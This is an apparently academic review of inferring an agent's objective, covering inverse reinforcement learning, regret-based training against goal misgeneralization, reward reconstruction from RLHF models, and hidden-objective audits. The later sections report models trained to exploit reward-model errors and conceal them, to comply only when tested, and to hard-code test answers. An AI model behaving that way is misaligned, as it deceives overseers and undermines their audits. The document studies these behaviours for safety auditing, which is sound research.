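In the maze experiment, an expert headed for the nearest of three goal squares and avoided lava. An observer who chose three mazes and saw two runs in each located all three goals and the lava. An observer who kept watching the same maze found only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some blocked the expert's path. On simulated robots, choosing the environments was less consistently better than picking them at random. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, chosen environments led to a score of 80 for a swimming robot, compared with 45 for random ones, but both methods led to a score of 40 for a running robot.

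*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the dynamics under which to watch an expert. The observer first watches the expert under each available set of dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses the dynamics under which behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward it knows least about. The method guarantees that after n rounds, the worst shortfall of a policy based on the estimate, across all the available dynamics, is at most roughly proportional to 1/n, a rate that does not depend on how many sets of dynamics there are. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert's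 choices are. If some part of the reward affects behaviour under none of the available dynamics, no amount of data will reveal it, and the estimate may fail in an environment where that part matters.

### Why a high average return is not enough

A trainer already has the reward function and wants an agent that pursues it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal, where returns lie between 0 and 1. Only distinguishing levels can penalise the best policies for the proxy. The danger arises when these levels are rare in training but common in deployment.

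Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return is within ε of it. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these near-optimal policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there.

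The alternative is to minimise the agent's largest regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary, usually another program, chooses levels that make this gap as large as possible, and the agent trains on them. By the second theorem, any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

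Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, C is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.02. The first theorem then works like this:

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In the 99% of training levels that are non-distinguishing, it loses nothing.
2. In the other 1%, it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most 0.01, within the tolerance of 0.02.
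3. In deployment, it can lose more than 0.5 in each of the 90% of levels that are distinguishing, for an average loss of more than 0.45.

An agent that can see which level it is in could, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The second theorem relies on this. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

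If the distinguishing levels are all copies of the test corridor, an agent that always steps right loses 0.9 in each. Its average loss is 0.009 in training but 0.81 in deployment. An adversary would show the agent only the test corridor until its regret there fell to 0.02. At that regret, an agent that walks straight to one end or the other would have to choose the coin about 98% of the time.

The first theorem shows that training could produce an agent that pursues the proxy, but not that this is likely. An agent that seeks the coin in every level is also within 0.02 of the best return. Inductive bias would decide which of the two agents training produces, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model it. It would matter less if training included more distinguishing levels. If these levels made up 10% of training, an agent within 0.02 of the best average return could lose at most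 0.2 on them on average, since 10% of 0.2 is 0.02.

The trainer does not have to know what the proxy is. Regret measures lost reward, so a large regret reveals an agent that seeks the wall, the corner or something nobody has thought of. Low return would be a much worse guide, because an adversary that minimised return could pick a level where a barrier blocks the coin. Every policy gets 0 in such a level, so the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze game, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's collection were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The resulting agents did badly even in levels like those that dominated training.

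### Testing adversarial training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three maze games based on those in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Most training levels of the third game have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that hoards keys wastes time. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

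Domain randomisation, the standard method, trains on levels drawn at random from the fixed mix. The other methods approximate an adversary. Prioritised level replay draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL also makes small changes to the kept levels and estimates regret in the new versions. The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever had in that level. The other subtracts it from the true maximum return, which a separate program calculates by solving the maze.

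Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy in the corner and key games until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods went for the cheese at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three games at every share above zero. But when the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents trained with regret-based methods still failed to get it in certain positions.

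Regret-based training took about twice as much computing time as domain randomisation in the first two games, but training domain randomisation for longer did not fully close the gap in robustness. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, it was still less robust after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

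A variation on the dish game shows how much inductive bias matters. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiment, six identical grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When the researchers used one grid for each, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish grid made domain randomisation much more likely to fail. The copies made the dish easier to learn from, much as greater visibility did for the wall in the simple model of coin and wall, but they left the rewards and levels unchanged.

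The replay adversary and the main version of ACCEL did not help when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels. Replay can select only levels that turn up in its random draws, and ACCEL's changes could move walls but not the cheese. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese as well, it found distinguishing levels even with none in the mix.

The other failure was in the key game, where ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation. High returns are hard to reach by chance when a maze has only three chests, so the highest recorded return was too low and the estimated regret was too small. ACCEL therefore filled its collection with other levels. ACCEL's ability to make new levels seems to have made the error worse, since replay with the same estimate was less affected.

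### What the guarantee requires

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can use in training. If the designer cannot create a level where the coin is away from the wall, every available level is non-distinguishing, and an agent that seeks the wall has zero regret in all of them. A designer can usually move a coin in a simulator, but it is much harder to simulate convincingly what an agent would do with powers it will have only after deployment.

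The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that designers may get it wrong in just these unusual cases. An adversary could then increase the error's effect on training. Suppose a faulty program rewards the agent for going to the wall in one level out of a hundred. Under ordinary training, that level has little influence. But an agent that seeks the coin has a measured regret of 0.9 there, so an adversary would pick the level repeatedly and train the agent to go to the wall in it. Distinguishing levels also cannot expose an agent that seeks reward itself and knows what earns it, because such an agent has no regret in any level.

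The guarantee also depends on how well the adversary finds high-regret levels. If the levels it chooses fall η short of the largest possible regret, the guaranteed limit on the agent's loss rises from ε to ε + η. An adversary that never finds the test corridor misses a regret of 0.9, which raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.92 and makes the guarantee almost useless.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current adversaries are often weak. In some of their mazes, a locked door blocks the only route to the goal, so the agent must fetch a key first. Few random mazes have this feature, and methods that rely on random mazes failed as the mazes grew larger. The usual estimates of regret also missed the hardest levels. One gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, and another cannot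 measure regret until the agent has had at least one successful run.

Their alternative estimate compares the agent's results with the best result its own value model predicted along the way. Combined with a program that builds each maze as the agent explores it, this estimate consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger mazes. However, the value model can be too optimistic about impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues score any level the agent has never solved as zero. This rule could make goal misgeneralization harder to correct, because an agent that always runs to the wall may never solve a level with the coin elsewhere. The adversary would then discard the level the agent most needs to train on.

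The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 and can't see whether the coin is at the left or right end. Choosing a direction at random gives a regret of 0.45 in both cases, and no policy has a smaller worst case, so minimax training does not favour either direction. If the coin is on the left throughout deployment, the agent loses 0.45 on average, although always going left would have lost nothing.

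### Learning about an agent and changing it

The observer and the trainer look for similar situations, and both can use regret to find them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' observer looks for environments where a policy based on its best guess about the reward would do badly, while the trainer's adversary looks for levels where the agent does badly. In the corridor, both would choose the test level.

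A trainer can often collect far more data than an observer. An observer's data often come from human experts, whose time is expensive, so Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a method that could work with six runs. A simulated agent can practise almost without limit, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained theirs for hundreds of millions of steps. A trainer can therefore draw thousands of random levels in the hope that a few are useful.

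More basically, the observer's experiments don't change the agent's objective. Each experiment rules out some reward functions, and the order of the experiments doesn't affect which ones remain. The observer has to assume something about how the agent plans, which the trainer doesn't. Only the trainer needs rewards, and they must be correct in every level, because training on each level changes the agent.

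The order of training can affect which objective an agent learns. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents to reach one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. The result is only suggestive here, because Brown and Young changed the goal between stages instead of keeping one goal and adding levels that distinguish it from a proxy. Still, it gives designers a reason to introduce such levels early, before a proxy is established.

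Successful training also reveals less about the agent's objective than successful observation, which identifies the objective up to representational ambiguity. A successfully trained agent earns nearly as much reward as possible in every level the adversary could choose, but it may be pursuing either the coin or something else that coincides with the coin in all of those levels.

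## Inferring a trained agent's objective from its behaviour and internals

The designer of the corridor knows exactly which steps earned reward, but not whether the trained agent will try to reach the coin, reach the wall or end the episode as quickly as possible. To find out, the designer has to watch the agent and rule out objectives, as an observer would with a mouse in a maze.

### What knowing the training reward adds

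The designer does start with evidence that the observer lacks. By Bayes' rule,

p(objective | behaviour, training) ∝ p(behaviour | objective) × p(objective | training).

An outside observer has to guess the last factor, but the designer knows that the agent earned a high reward in training. As Langosco and colleagues point out, the agent's objective must therefore have been correlated with that reward. A competent agent whose objective was to stay by the left-hand wall would have scored 0, so the designer can rule out that objective before watching any runs. The coin, the right-hand wall and the end of the episode remain possible objectives.

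For small agents, the designer can measure this factor by training many that differ only in their random seeds, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. If 90 of 100 such agents run to the wall, the next one probably will too. Training that many large language models would be far too expensive, and the method detects only differences that appear in the tests.

A designer can also give the training reward too much weight because it is what they intended. Suppose the designer is 99% sure that the agent seeks the coin and puts the other 1% on the wall, then sees the agent take two steps right in the test corridor, away from the coin. If an agent steps towards its goal except that, with probability ε, it picks a direction at random, and every ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then two steps right have a probability of 7/12 if the agent seeks the wall and 1/12 if it seeks the coin. The odds shift towards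 the wall by a factor of 7, and the designer is still 93% sure of the coin. After n steps right, the factor is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. After five such runs, or ten steps right, the factor is 2,047 and the designer's confidence in the coin falls below 5%.

In the training level, the factor is 1 however many runs the designer watches.

### Agents, devices and the list of candidates

Langosco and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, comparing goal-seeking agents with goalless devices using a method Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. The setting was a 20 × 20 grid with one marked goal square.

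The candidate goals were every accessible square, plus the marked goal wherever it was. All had equal weight, and the agent made random moves at an unknown rate ε, as in the corridor calculation. Each device detected only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and had a fixed move for each case. With four possible moves, there were 256 devices. They also had equal weight and sometimes moved at random.

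Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with scripts instead of training agents. In the table, a lower figure in the middle columns means the explanation gives the path a higher probability.

| Scripted path | −log probability under agents | −log probability under devices | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
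| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting place, random moves unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost capability, as Langosco and colleagues wanted. But an agent with the wrong goal gets the same 0.9999 as an agent with the right one, because the last column gives only the probability that the path was directed at some goal. Identifying the goal requires comparing the candidates. A path to the goal's old square favours "reach that square" over "reach the marked goal". When the goal is still in that square, both candidates predict every step, so they keep their equal starting weights.

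The answer also depends on which candidate objectives are listed. This list contains single squares and the marked goal, but nothing like "keep moving right", which is what the CoinRun agent seemed to do. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

The method also assumes that no candidate agent does worse than chance, since the rate of random moves runs from 0 to 1. This excludes an agent whose reward function penalises reaching the goal but which acts to minimise reward, a possibility the planner–reward theorem would otherwise allow. Langosco and colleagues mention an alternative that assumes less, which is to train agents on each candidate reward function and see how often they produce the observed path, but they consider it intractable. The result would also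 depend on the levels used for training. Agents rewarded for the coin in the original CoinRun levels often run past it to the wall, so a calculation based on those levels would count such a run as evidence for the coin objective.

### Reconstructing rewards from language models

Researchers can't list every goal a language model might have, so they fit a reward function to the difference between its responses before and after reinforcement learning. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate people's judgements and then supplies the rewards.

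Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues made an early attempt to infer a trained model's objective in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover the reward by the max-margin method. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell originally proposed this method to choose one reward function out of the many that fit. It picks one that puts the expert's behaviour ahead of every alternative by a margin.

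Joselowitz and colleagues defined the reward as a weighted sum of the base model's internal features. The loss depended on x, the reward for a non-toxic text minus the reward for a toxic one. It was −x when x was positive and −2x when x was negative, which gave wrongly ranked pairs twice the weight. On human-labelled test sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

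Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller size, the estimated chance of a toxic continuation was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger size, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward classified toxicity correctly only about 50% of the time. They see this as a way to detect faulty training. But this accuracy measures how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, so a low score could also come from a model that has learned to pursue something else.

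Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these performed similarly well but gave very different rewards. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded clean text. This is unsurprising, since the loss depends only on differences between rewards and keeps falling as the gap between them widens, so it fixes neither their scale nor their zero point. They regard the variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference. But versions that differ only in scale and an added constant rank all texts identically, so choosing between them expresses no preference about what the model should write.

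### The log-ratio formula and its missing constant

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a formula for what RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly. The training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model, π_E the trained one, x a prompt and y a response, the best policy is

π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

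where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Responses that training made more likely must have had higher rewards. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and it can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose the original model chose equally often between two responses, the trained model chooses the first 88% of the time, and β is 1. The first response's reward is then higher by about 2, but rewards of 2 and 0, 102 and 100, or 0 and −2 all fit.

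This constant is a special case of potential shaping, an ambiguity that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If each prompt is a state and the episode ends after one response, the potential becomes one unknown number per prompt. We can therefore use the reconstructed reward to compare two responses to the same prompt, but not to tell whether the model prefers one prompt to another. That preference could matter if the agent can steer a conversation.

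*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one way to get the missing numbers, which is to know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. If the original model were such a policy, the two replies would have rewards of 1 and −1. But someone would have to know this from another source, and a model is unlikely to do equally well on every prompt.

Beigi and colleagues avoid calculating Z(x) by training a network to compare responses. They give the network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to score the trained model's response highest. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of this comparison. To test the method, they trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models and compared the network's scores with the true rewards. They describe the correlation as at least 0.89 in every case, but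 their detailed results are somewhat lower, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The scores and true rewards ranked 84–88% of response pairs in the same order.

A high correlation in this test requires that the method recover what the trained model pursues and that the model pursue its training reward. A low correlation would be ambiguous because either condition could have failed. The formula assumes that training reached the best possible policy, which replaces the observer's assumption about the planner.

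### From the sampled prompts to others

"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" have a correlation of 1 across the eight state-action pairs of the training corridor, but −0.2 across the six new pairs in the test corridor. A correlation of 0.89 on sampled prompts therefore supports predictions about similar prompts, but provides little evidence about prompts where features that occurred together in the sample no longer do.

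Training a new model on the reconstructed reward is a harder test, because training pushes the new model towards whatever the reward function scores highly, including responses that nobody sampled. When GPT-4 compared responses from models trained on Beigi and colleagues' reward functions with responses from the original models, the new models won 46–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if GPT-4 could not tell them apart. The prompts were still not chosen to distinguish between rival objectives.

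Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, got a less reassuring result from a similar test. They inferred a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. Each reward function was a weighted sum of text features, and the weights had independent normal priors centred on zero. Over five rounds, they updated the distribution using pairs of responses, one from a model trained to avoid toxicity and one from the original model. A new model trained on rewards inferred after the first round wrote repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward, without producing such text.

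Their distribution can also warn an auditor about unfamiliar text. The uncertainty about a text's reward rose with its distance from the data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this follows from the method. If σᵢ² is the remaining variance of weight i and φᵢ is the text's value for feature i, the variance of the reward is

Σ σᵢ² φᵢ².

Bou and colleagues scale the features so that their average over the data is zero, so the variance grows as a text moves away from that average, whatever the model pursues there. High variance is a useful warning that a text is far from the average, but the inferred objective can still be wrong where the variance is low. If the model's real objective depends on something the features miss, the distribution can narrow around a wrong answer.

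A model's behaviour could depend on whether it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls two hypotheses about a model equivalent under a test if they lead to the same distribution of observations. If a model can respond to signs that it is in a test, then compliance in any finite set of tests fits both a model that always complies and one that complies only when tested. The proof of this result assumes that policies can be flexible enough to make this switch. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply only when tested, which shows that such a model can exist but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. More tests of the same kind would not separate the two hypotheses, so an auditor would need information beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

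### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective, then asked teams who knew nothing about the objective to identify it.

They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it, partly by reinforcement learning, to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which this second stage had never rewarded. When a news article in the prompt described a new error, the model exploited it more often than it adopted similar biases attributed to other groups, such as academic reviewers. Like the later experiments with opposite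 beliefs about a grader, this test distinguishes a general aim of pleasing the reward model from a collection of habits.

The teams had to explain one odd behaviour, the model's tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the invented errors.

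| Team | Access | Outcome | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Model's responses only | Failed | over 14 | over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a network into many features, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts where each feature is most active. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One was also active on the documents about reward-model errors. Team 2 catalogued the model's strange behaviours and traced them to a related feature. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's responses, phrased as if the model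 were privately noting what not to mention. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. The team was about to run that search when it found the same documents through a fictional name that recurred in the data.

Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model to show each one separately. The other teams could check this in the training data, where the examples from the later stages contained no poems with the odd ending. Training data can thus show which behaviours a common cause has to explain.

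However, the model would describe all 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study. Team 4 failed because it didn't know what to ask, so its failure doesn't show that behaviour left the objective undetermined.

### What the parameters and data each contributed

Team 3 was allowed to inspect the parameters but used only the model's responses and the training data. The data therefore seem to have mattered more than the parameters, although the four teams differed in size and background, so the comparison was poorly controlled. The data were also unusually helpful because about one document in 10,000 openly described the errors, whereas a real model's objective may not appear in any document.

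The feature that Team 1 found with a sparse autoencoder might have responded only to the topic of AI behaviour, although the team's success first seemed to show that the method had uncovered information in the model that its answers did not reveal. Marks and colleagues gave the team's sentence to an ordinary search tool, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and has no access to the audited model, and one of the incriminating documents came 20th.

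That explanation fits other evidence less well. Features about reward-model errors were also active while the model was adding an unwanted verse or an unnecessary atomic number, where the text mentions neither AI nor rewards. In 100 ordinary conversations, Marks and colleagues also found 83 features that were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of these concerned reward-model errors. Searching by meaning would not have connected the unwanted additions or the marker with the documents. Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools can in principle help auditors, but that more blind trials are needed to show whether they do in practice.

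Marks and colleagues tested whether a feature causes a behaviour by raising or lowering the feature's activity and measuring how much more or less likely the behaviour became. The size of the effect usually made sense, but its direction often did not. For some behaviours, strengthening a feature about reward-model errors made the model less likely to exploit the error. An auditor relying on this result alone would conclude that the feature restrained the model. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

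### Repeating the audit on other models

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the hidden-objective model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Training this version to conceal its objective worked better than it had for the original. Marks and colleagues had found that the original revealed its objective in 11.4% of attempts when asked to continue a text about "the assistant", and in 1.2% when asked to write the user's next message. In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

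The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder that other people had trained on the original Llama model. One feature was active when the new model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or exploited other errors, and when it read the documents about those errors. This suggests that behaviours that look unrelated share a mechanism. But in the original model, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers knew what they were looking for and did not run a new game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature as important.

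In *AuditBench*, a broader comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation. An AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which did not look inside the audited model, raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made results slightly worse on models with the stronger kind.

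Finding relevant evidence was often not enough to identify the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The researchers note that more capable investigators may need less help. *AuditBench* also sets an easier task than the game did, since the investigator only has to identify a behaviour, not explain its purpose.

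All these tests use objectives or behaviours that someone planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits based on a model's responses succeeded much more often when the model readily described its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Auditors may therefore do worse than these tests suggest when an objective arose gradually in training and the model has never seen it described.

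### What internal evidence assumes

The planner–reward theorem applies to an observer who knows only the agent's policy. Agents with identical policies can differ in their parameters and training data, so the theorem does not rule out learning more about an agent's objective from these. But an auditor needs further assumptions to infer the objective from the agent's internal mechanisms.

Two corridor agents can always behave alike and differ only in their parameters. Agent A calculates a number for each cell, higher nearer the coin, and steps towards the highest. Agent B calculates a number that is lower nearer the coin and steps towards the lowest. If A's numbers are values and B's are costs, both agents want the coin. But if B's numbers are also values, B wants to avoid the coin and always makes the worst choice by its own standards. Most people would reject this reading of B because they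 assume that agents generally choose what they value. That assumption does not come from the parameters, though a designer who only wants to predict where the agents will go does not need it.

Other assumptions do affect predictions. One is that a feature means the same in new situations as in the texts researchers used to interpret it. The Llama feature that responded to both chemistry and reward-model errors shows how this can fail.

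Inferring an objective from an agent's internals also assumes that the agent uses what it represents. Marks and colleagues' model learned about the errors from training on the invented documents, but it exploited them about as rarely as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku until further training taught it to. An auditor who found this information in its parameters before that further training and took it for an objective would have been wrong. The auditor also has to decide which part of a system to examine. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest value to the wall, while the actor ran straight through it.

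Marks and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining an objective through consistent behaviour in a wide variety of settings, including new ones, whether or not the model represents the objective internally. Internal evidence can then suggest which objective to test for, but behaviour in new settings determines whether the model has it. Someone who requires an internal representation of a goal could reach a different verdict about the same agent. For example, the one-parameter corridor agent walks right in every level, so it behaves as if it wanted to reach the right-hand wall, but it has nowhere to store a goal.
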